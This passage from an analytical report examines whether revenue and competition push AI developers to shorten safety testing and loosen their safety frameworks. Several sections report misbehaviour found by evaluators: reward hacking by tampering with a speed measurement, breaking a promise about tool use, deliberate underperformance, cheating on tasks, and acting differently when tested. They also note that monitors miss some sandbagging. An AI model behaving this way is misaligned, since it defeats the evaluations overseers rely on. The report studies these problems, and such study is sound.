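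On these accounts, the lead changed hands about three times in under a year. The count is rough because the commentators were judging different things, such as business sales and everyday usefulness, but no company seems to have held the lead for much more than half a year. The "code red" is the clearest case here of a rival's release changing what a company did. OpenAI took people off other commercial projects, and the memos as reported mention no cut to safety work.

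Developers of closed models also face pressure from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that these trailed the best closed models by only about four months, according to Yeni Safak. A developer that holds back a finished model for six weeks therefore loses about a third of the time in which customers have no free alternative of the same quality. The loss may be smaller in practice, because some developers train their models on a rival's outputs, which they cannot do until the rival releases its model.

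Customers are already moving much of their work to cheaper models. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Moonshot, a Chinese company, was selling its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI cut prices by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

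Cheap models took the traffic, but nearly two-thirds of what customers spent on Vercel still went to Anthropic, whose models are expensive. Vercel's customers are not typical of all buyers, but if the pattern is general, a developer can charge high prices only while its models are clearly better than the cheap ones. Falling behind would therefore be costly even for a company with loyal customers. In the two-firm example from the previous section, the temptation to rush depends on how much of the market a faster rival can take, and these figures suggest that a rival could take a good deal of it within months.

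### Spending promised years ahead

Computing power is Anthropic's largest expense. The table's half-year figures come from The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, and its third-quarter figures come from Sacra, an investment research firm. The full-year 2025 cost comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Cost as a share of revenue |
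|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 201% |
| All of 2025 | $4.59 billion | $7.3 billion | 159% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | 55% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 58% |

Investors paid for most of Anthropic's computing power until 2026. Revenue from customers has since more than covered it, although the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity secured through short-term commitments, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Such capacity costs much more than capacity under a multi-year contract. A developer can avoid the extra cost by booking far ahead, but then it must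 pay for chips before it knows how many its customers will use.

According to Reuters, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of non-cancellable computing commitments at the end of 2025, and its total long-term commitments exceeded $417 billion by early 2026. The amended prospectus puts the total at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of sales at the third quarter's pace. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that this total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under agreements with no fixed amount.

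Press reports give several other totals because they counted different contracts. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) gives $807 billion, the sum of the contracts in the first public version of the prospectus, including some that Anthropic can cancel. Reuters counted at least $518 billion over ten years. About 80% of that sum is in contracts that Anthropic either cannot end or must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a Bulgarian newspaper report based on Reuters. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion by 2029, with payments rising to about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. From 2027 it can leave that deal with 90 days' notice, which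 would cost a little over $9 billion in fees.

Rivals have made commitments as large or larger. In late 2025, OpenAI had cloud commitments of $1.4 trillion and was forecasting an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, according to Asianet Newsable. The large technology companies began the race with huge profits, but by 2026 some of them were also asking investors for money. In June, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. By October, Meta was seeking up to $95 billion, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

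Fixed chip contracts increase the profit Anthropic loses when it delays a model. The payments are the same whether the model comes out in March or in May, so a delay doesn't add to them. But if Anthropic could stop paying for chips whenever sales fell, the savings would offset part of the lost revenue. Under a fixed contract it saves nothing, so nearly every dollar of lost sales is a dollar of lost profit.

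The contracts also depend on sales growth that has not happened yet. Anthropic had $69.8 billion of payments due in the year after September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If its sales stayed at the third quarter's level, it would take in about $68 billion over that year, and it would also have salaries to pay. This answers the objection that a company a hundred times larger can bear a loss a hundred times larger. A company that has already committed the revenue it expects next year has less room for delay than its current sales suggest.

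### What a six-week delay might cost

Anthropic told investors in its revised prospectus that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. On Mowshowitz's stronger reading of the document, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic also warned, in a passage Yeni Safak quotes, that its own precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" who accept no such limits.

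That sentence states the incentive behind race pressure almost exactly, but lawyers fill the risk section of a prospectus with anything that might later hurt investors, and Anthropic's runs to 94 pages. The sentence does not show how large the company thinks the effect is, or whether it has ever weakened a safety measure because of it. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, presumably because investors would not like it. In the same prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

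Yeni Safak also reports that models less than six months old produced more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. Fast growth alone would produce a figure nearly as high, so the figure doesn't show that a developer without a new model would soon lose most of its sales. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.6 times its revenue in the first. If customers had kept spending as much on older models as in the first quarter and put every additional dollar into newer ones, the newer models would have supplied 72% of third-quarter revenue without any customer moving existing spending to them. Many customers also switch to a new model simply because it is available, and would otherwise have kept paying for the old one.

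A rough calculation gives a better idea of the amount at stake. It is an invented example built on Anthropic's published revenue, not an estimate by the company. Suppose revenue would have grown by another 47% in the fourth quarter, from $16.96 billion to $24.9 billion. Now suppose a delay moves the whole path of growth back by six weeks, so that the company always earns what it would otherwise have earned six weeks earlier. A quarter has 13 weeks. If revenue grows at a rate *g* per quarter, the share of a quarter's revenue that the company loses is

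1 − (1 + *g*)^(−6/13).

With *g* = 0.47, this is 16%, or $4.0 billion. The company would still earn $20.9 billion, 23% more than in the third quarter.

The loss depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Growth per quarter | Share of revenue lost | Amount lost in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 144%, as in the second quarter of 2026 | 34% | $3.9 billion out of $11.6 billion |
| 47%, as in the third quarter, continued into the fourth | 16% | $4.0 billion out of $24.9 billion |
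| 10% in the fourth quarter | 4% | $0.8 billion out of $18.7 billion |

The same six-week delay would have cost about as many dollars in the second quarter as in the fourth, but twice as much as a share of revenue, because the company would have been less than half the size. A developer with huge sales but slow growth loses little by waiting. Race pressure from lost sales should therefore be strongest while revenue is rising fastest, and it may ease later even as revenue reaches new records. The original prediction that larger revenue would make developers less careful was based on the size of the companies and did not account for their growth.

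The $4.0 billion figure is close to an upper limit for the next quarter because it is calculated as if all growth stopped for six weeks. Holding back one model would not stop Anthropic from signing new customers, improving its applications or bringing more chips into service, and existing customers would keep finding new uses for the models they have. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, which means that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier were now spending about $900. Newer models produced some of that increase, but companies also need time to work AI into their operations, and they can keep doing that without a new release.

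If computing capacity limits sales, the loss from a delay is even smaller. Anthropic paid a premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter, which suggests that customers wanted more than it could easily supply. A company in that position can use its chips to run an older model while it delays the new one, although it may have to charge less.

The third quarter offers a crude check. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic spent much of it with models that users liked less than OpenAI's. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion, though growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Weaker models were not the only cause of the slowdown, since very fast growth rarely lasts and some observers also blamed the season. Mowshowitz expected a strong fourth quarter after the release of Opus 5.5. If that happens, it will suggest that customers who leave during a weak period return for a better model, and that the cost of a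 short delay is mostly temporary.

A lasting loss is still possible, and it would be much more expensive. If Anthropic never made up the six weeks, it would lose the same 16% of revenue in every later quarter for as long as growth continued at 47%. Its customers can leave easily, since most pay by usage, and Muppidi and Hirsch note that many have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. Losing one of them for good could cost more over a year than the smaller of the two fourth-quarter losses above. A company that uses its best models to build their successors might also fall further behind with each generation. But nobody has published evidence that a delay of a few weeks has ever caused a frontier developer a lasting loss, and the third claim,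 that delay becomes more costly, depends on such a loss.

### Investors' money can buy time

Anthropic can afford to wait far better than its incentives alone suggest. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, so the whole $4.0 billion from the example would have been 3% of its reserves. It earned more than $1 billion in interest in the first half of the year, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months, according to Sacra. The share sale and a private placement then raised over $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The founders sold some of those shares, but about $105 billion went to the company before fees. Together with its September reserves, that would cover more than three years of contract payments at the coming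 year's level, even if Anthropic had no sales revenue.

A developer with such reserves can still pay its suppliers after missing a quarter's sales. A developer that depends on its next funding round can't, and a late model might cause that round to fail. Mauricio thought, in the 2021 discussion, that early revenue of this kind might let a developer slow down. Anthropic's revenue has given it enough money to survive without the long technical lead he had in mind, which it still lacks.

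Investors can also add to the pressure, especially just before a company sells shares. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026, but lowered their estimate to about $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month. Technology shares were also falling, so slower growth was probably not the only reason. If the final share price had been 25% lower, Anthropic would have raised about $26 billion less, more than six times the revenue lost in the six-week example. A company about to sell shares therefore has much more to lose from a disappointing quarter than one that has just sold them. Anthropic delayed training before its listing, when this pressure should have been high. On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, it paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release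 of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Some rivals profit from Anthropic's success. Amazon and Google sell competing models, but each also owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, supplies it with computing power and takes a fee on sales through its platform. In the 2013 race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more care when they lose less from a rival's victory. Google's stake should therefore make it more careful, though as a supplier it also earns more when Anthropic expands faster. OpenAI has no comparable interest in Anthropic's success.

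Mauricio had also suggested that shareholders might push executives to put profit before safety. Anthropic's shareholders have little legal power to do so. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The seven founders keep 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects four of the seven directors.

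Shareholders without a vote can still sell their shares, and the share price affects everyone whose pay includes stock. Anthropic's listing made thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. Amodei told CNBC on the day of the listing that the company hoped to earn an investment-grade credit rating and borrow. Lenders have no vote either, but they will charge more if they doubt that Anthropic's sales will keep up with the contracts it has signed.

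## Time for safety testing before release

A developer that wants to release a model sooner can most easily shorten the period between the end of training and the release. Outsiders seldom know how long that period lasted, and customers cannot tell a model tested for two weeks from one tested for ten. Since 2024, employees and outside testers have complained several times that OpenAI leaves too little time for safety tests. These complaints bear directly on the last step of the prediction, in which competition makes developers less careful. However, most of them come from anonymous sources, and few public documents give the dates needed to confirm them.

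### From a finished model to its release

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and keep adjusting the model until shortly before release. Meanwhile, their staff test successive checkpoints to see whether the model refuses dangerous requests and whether users can trick it into complying. They also measure how much it could help someone who got past the refusals. For that purpose, OpenAI trains a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the biosecurity group SecureBio found that the version with safeguards refused every prompt in its longer biology exercises, so only the helpful-only version could show what the model was able to do.

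Outside evaluators also test models before release, usually under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models on 16 April 2025. According to their system card, the evaluators included METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks a model can complete on its own; Apollo Research, which looks for deception; and Pattern Labs, which tests hacking skills. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also had early access.

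The developer then fixes what it can. Before GPT-5's release, two outside groups spent two weeks testing for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. OpenAI changed some of its safeguards before the release and left other work for later.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group compares test results with the thresholds in the company's safety framework. It decided that o3 did not reach the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, hacking or AI self-improvement. Anthropic has told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may miss abilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Developers report their tests in a system card (some companies call it a model card), which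 they normally publish with the model.

If outside evaluators have to start before a model is finished, they test a checkpoint that later training may improve. If they have only days, they may underestimate the model, because elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance, takes time. Evaluators try different instructions and tools, and they rewrite the scaffold, which is the software that lets the model act step by step. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Small changes to the scaffold improved the results substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. Users have months after release to make the same improvements. If a tester finds a serious fault two days before the launch, the developer must postpone the launch or release the model with the fault.

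### The launches of early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had built similar chatbots but had not released them to the general public. Within weeks its managers declared a "code red", according to the *New York Times*. In January 2023 the newspaper reported on an internal presentation that set out plans to "recalibrate" the risk Google would accept and to speed up its ethics reviews. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to users on 21 March. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tried Bard before the launch had called it a "pathological liar" and asked the company not to release it. Bloomberg also reported that the head of Google's responsible innovation team had overruled colleagues who judged Bard unready. She replied that she had referred the decision to senior executives, who chose a limited, experimental launch.

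Microsoft presented a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Within ten days, users had published long conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. It told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and limited users to five exchanges a session.

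Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, defended this way of working in an interview with Axios that month. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him as saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." He had a point, since no lab can reproduce everything that millions of people will try, but a tester could have tried a two-hour conversation in an afternoon.

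If the press accounts are right, Google loosened its reviews in direct response to a rival, which makes this one of the clearest cases of race pressure in the period. Google feared losing search advertising, and Microsoft hoped to take some of it. Neither yet earned much from chatbots, so AI revenue had little to do with the decision. The harm at stake was modest, mostly false answers and disturbing conversations, so the episode is weak evidence of what either company would have done with a model it thought could help build a weapon.

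OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It said that it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned with users' intentions, and more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour. Critics measure every later release against this standard, but it is less exacting than it sounds. ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, was given only early versions to test. OpenAI spent much of the six months making the model more useful and accurate as well as safer. On the day of the release, Microsoft confirmed that Bing's chatbot had been running on GPT-4 since its launch, so members of the public had already been using a version of the model for five weeks.

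### Complaints from testers at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July the *Washington Post* reported (in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal) that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. Three people familiar with the matter spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. The tests took one week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

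Windows Central reported that OpenAI acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its safety team but denied cutting corners. A member of the team that ran the tests told the *Post* that it had not skipped any, but that the company had since decided not to work that way again. The two accounts mostly agree on the facts. The company fixed the launch date first and fitted the tests into the time left. None of the sources claimed that a longer test would have found something dangerous, and GPT-4o was not a large advance in the abilities that worried them. The party invitation may be the most telling detail, because staff who have already accepted it know what result their managers expect.

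In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The newspaper's eight sources also said that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". A person who worked on GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

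These sources were better placed than the three in the *Post* because there were more of them and some worked outside the company. Outside testers know exactly how long they had the model, but not what the company's own staff did in that time. Employees can compare one model with the next, though each may see only part of the work. Some researchers also said that OpenAI no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons, though its card for o3, published days later, reports biological tests by its own staff and by both government institutes. The more specific complaint in the *Financial Times* was that OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models on biological data, to see how dangerous a determined user could make them, but had done so only with older, weaker models.

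OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. It also said that the checkpoints it tested were "basically identical" to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

Automation works well for some tests, such as putting thousands of forbidden questions to a model overnight and grading the replies. It helps less where people must decide what a result means. When METR examined a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 test runs as possible cheating. Staff then read the flagged runs and found that only 14 involved actual cheating, according to METR's report. Automation also doesn't lengthen the time available for repairs.

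Testing a near-final checkpoint is reasonable if the last changes are small, but only the developer knows whether they are. One former employee told the *Financial Times* that releasing a different model from the one tested was bad practice.

### What evaluators found in the time they had

OpenAI's system card for o3 confirms that METR's work lasted 15 days and used earlier checkpoints, although the company says it also gave outside assessors the final candidates. METR said it did the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with simple scaffolds, and that more elicitation would probably raise the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

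Even so, METR found that in 5 of 24 attempts to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the code that measured the program's speed. Apollo Research observed it promising not to use a tool and then using it. METR did not think that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it was concerned that testing any fully trained model supports only limited assurances.

METR's complaint about the short o3 test is more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it, because METR has reason to be polite about the companies it tests. It accepts no payment, but it depends on them for access, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR (2026) says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential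 information.

Anthropic faced a similar choice in February 2025 but, by its own account, chose to delay. Days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff told Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing out their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round at a valuation above $60 billion. The staff offered to work without sleep and finish the extra tests in 72 hours. Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek that he refused because they would not do a good job. After almost a week, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late.

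Amodei called the delay "painful", and it counts as caution because the company gave up time when a rival was close. But the delay lasted only a few days, and the account comes from people it makes look good. By the same account, a serious doubt about biological weapons arose only days before the release. A longer schedule would have allowed the same tests without a delay.

### Late and missing system cards

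In 2025 three developers released important models without a system card. Until a developer writes up its tests, outsiders have to take its word about them. A late card does not prove that the tests were short, because a company can finish its tests and put off writing them up, although writing up finished tests takes little work.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. A Google executive said that the company considered the release experimental, had tested the model for safety, and would publish a card when the model became generally available. Anyone could already use the model, which Google described as its most intelligent. After the card was published, outside policy researchers complained that it contained too little detail for them to judge the tests.

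OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was "not a frontier model". That description seems fair, since OpenAI released the more capable o3 two days later with a full card. But a developer that decides which of its models count as frontier models can also decide which ones it has to report on.

The gap was longest at xAI, which released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card six weeks later, on 20 August. Safety researchers at two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly criticized the company. They could not know what tests xAI had run, only that it had published no results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The criticism may have helped prompt xAI to publish the card, which would be a small example of the race to the top, but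 xAI has not said so.

Such gaps also occurred before 2025. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, about 12 weeks after releasing the model. Companies that published late or not at all include Google and OpenAI, which were among the leaders at the time, as well as xAI, which was trying to catch up.

### Test windows from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The table shows when outside testers first had access, according to system cards and evaluators' reports. Empty cells mean that these documents give no date or answer.

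| Model | Evaluator | Outside access began | Release | Days between | Final version tested by this evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ARC Evals | | 14 March 2023 | | No |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | About 20 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 7 | No |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 1 April 2025 or earlier | 16 April 2025 | At least 15 | No, earlier checkpoints |
| GPT-5 | SecureBio | About 13 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | About 25 | |
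| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 15 | Yes, from 7 November |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | | 23 April 2026 | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | | | | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 3 September 2026 | | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | | 22 September 2026 | | |

The GPT-4.5 date comes from METR, which had an earlier checkpoint a week before release. The GPT-5 date is a label on the version SecureBio tested, and may be when OpenAI produced that version rather than when SecureBio received it. Microsoft's testers spent "several weeks" on GPT-5, so some outsiders may have had it for longer.

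After GPT-4, the known testing periods range from one week to just under four, with no steady decline. The large drop came between GPT-4, which had months of testing, and GPT-4o, whose tests for catastrophic risks took one week in 2024. OpenAI's revenue run rate then grew about ninefold between the end of 2024 and October 2026, but the few dates available show no further drop. This timing fits the arrival of serious competition after ChatGPT better than it fits revenue growth. Four dates, all for one company's models, are not enough to establish the cause, and the dates for 2026, which would be the most useful, are missing.

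Evaluators are getting the final version of the model more often. They lacked it for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, but had it for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their results also appear sooner. According to the list in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR published its report on GPT-4o in August 2024, 86 days after the model's release, and its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, 39 days after release. Its reports on o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 5.5 appeared on the day of release.

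The same list has no report on Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra, two of the most powerful models of 2026, though they may still have had outside tests. OpenAI certainly spent more than a few days on Astra. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company announced on 7 August that it was delaying the model because hackers might misuse it, and the rollout began 27 days later. In late October, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was still in its evaluation period, about four weeks after Google announced it. He did not say who was evaluating it.

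Little of a two-week testing window may be useful, as METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the later one as final. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. Almost all the results in the published report date from after this warning, and METR sent OpenAI a first draft on 14 November. METR therefore had two days of the 15-day window for its main tests before the first draft, and five more before the release.

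### Why days are an imperfect measure

OpenAI now releases models much more often. GPT-4o came 14 months after GPT-4, whereas METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol about nine weeks after the release of GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra followed ten weeks after that report. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors new models increase customers' usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Testing a model for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would also put a developer at a much greater disadvantage today. Free models are only about four months behind the frontier, so an equally good one might be available to download before the testing ended.

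A model that improves only slightly on its predecessor may need less testing. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. It judged the new model a low-risk improvement. Because small improvements can add up to a large one, METR also projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead and considered whether the capabilities in even a pessimistic projection would be dangerous. It concluded that the risk would stay low unless progress broke sharply from the trend. If the trend holds, one assessment can cover several releases.

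The number of testers has also grown. More than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours attacking GPT-5, according to its system card. Microsoft added more than 70 of its own experts and ran almost a million automated hostile conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports outside evaluations by the British and American government institutes, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. It also mentions nearly 200 early-access partners, though these mainly gave feedback on real use.

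More people can make up for fewer days when the work can be divided. Four hundred people, for example, can try 400 kinds of attack at once. But adding people does not speed up the discovery of problems that a tester notices only after weeks with a model. One tester said that some of GPT-4's abilities took two months to find. Repairs also have to wait until the fault has been found.

More testing is not always more cautious. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, and then stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems, *The Philadelphia Inquirer* reported. A simple count of tests would make that decision look like a loss of caution.

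By 2026 cheating by models had given evaluators a problem that more time with the same tasks could not solve. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. If METR counted the cheating as failure, the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours. Counting it as success raised that figure to more than 270 hours. METR trusted neither number. It judged that the model was not much more capable than others, based partly on results OpenAI had shared and on the general trend. A tester in this position needs new tasks and more information from inside the company.

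Some models also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose to avoid losing abilities it needed for its assigned goal. Anthropic told investors that models' awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Wang and Soni.

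### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. This cooperation would be unexpected if the companies were simply racing each other. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other's tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

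Anthropic found o3 at least as well behaved as its own models in most of its tests, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate when testers posed as criminals or terrorists. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes. Because each company published some results that favoured its rival, these tests are more credible than a company's tests of its own products.

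These models were already on the market, so the tests delayed no release and lost neither company any sales. They show that fierce competitors can cooperate on safety when doing so causes little commercial harm. A rival would also be well qualified to test models before release, since it has the staff and the computing power, but it would then learn what was coming. Developers would be least willing to share the models for which secrecy matters most.

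### Models that may develop too fast to test

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may run short of time for testing, even though it wants to do more. Because its models now contribute to its research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that a flaw in one model could pass to its successors and be hard to detect. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic also said it may discover new abilities only after deployment and then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense.

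The prospectus contains no estimate of how likely this problem is, and the company has some influence over it. The company told investors that safety has to share limited funds with computing power and expensive staff. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. If AI speeds up research, the company could use part of the gain for testing, and competition can affect how much it chooses to use.

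METR doubts that testing just before release can solve the problem. A model could speed up AI research or sabotage its developer's work while it is being used inside the company, before it is released. METR also worries that if a later model shows fewer signs of misbehaviour, training may have taught it only to hide them. METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether this had happened. Anthropic has agreed to take in "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, which could replace a testing window of a few weeks with continuous access.

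Another way to keep up is to let AI do more of the testing. METR already used GPT-5 to look for deliberate underperformance in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though the monitor had missed about a fifth of the artificial examples in earlier trials. For the same evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that it did not rely on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety or evaluation work. It will be harder for any company to give that assurance and still finish its tests on time as models develop faster.

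## Changes to developers' written safety commitments

A dangerous test result affects a release only if the developer acts on it. Since 2023, several frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which capabilities require which safeguards. Developers have revised these frameworks many times. The revisions are better evidence than testing periods because the old and new wording is public, the dates are exact, and Anthropic usually explains its changes.

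### How a safety framework works

A framework begins with a capability threshold. When a model reaches it, the developer has to put certain safeguards in place. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic effects. For this threshold, Anthropic uses safeguards it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). They include separate AI programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security against thieves copying the model.

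A framework must also cover cases where a model is ready before its safeguards. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in early 2025, the company could deploy or store a model that was well below the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold but already had the required safeguards. Otherwise, Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce the risk. It could use quicker substitutes that gave the same protection. If none worked, it would withdraw the model or even delete it, and would not train another model as capable until its security met the required standard.

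A developer can loosen a framework without changing this last promise, for instance by raising a threshold or lowering the standard a safeguard must meet. "Looser" here means that the new text permits something the old text ruled out, whether or not the change was sensible.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. The company promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that keep the risk acceptable.

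From October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's written safety commitments allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The footnote was already a competitor clause, a passage that makes a developer's obligations depend on what its rivals do, though few people outside the field noticed it.

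The October 2024 version also loosened Anthropic's testing schedule, from a full assessment of its models every three months to one every six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to focus on testing often rather than testing well. It admitted on its policy page that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, but judged that these lapses had caused minimal risk. The same version made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for AI that can significantly speed up AI research.

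In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one, saying that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct groups. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

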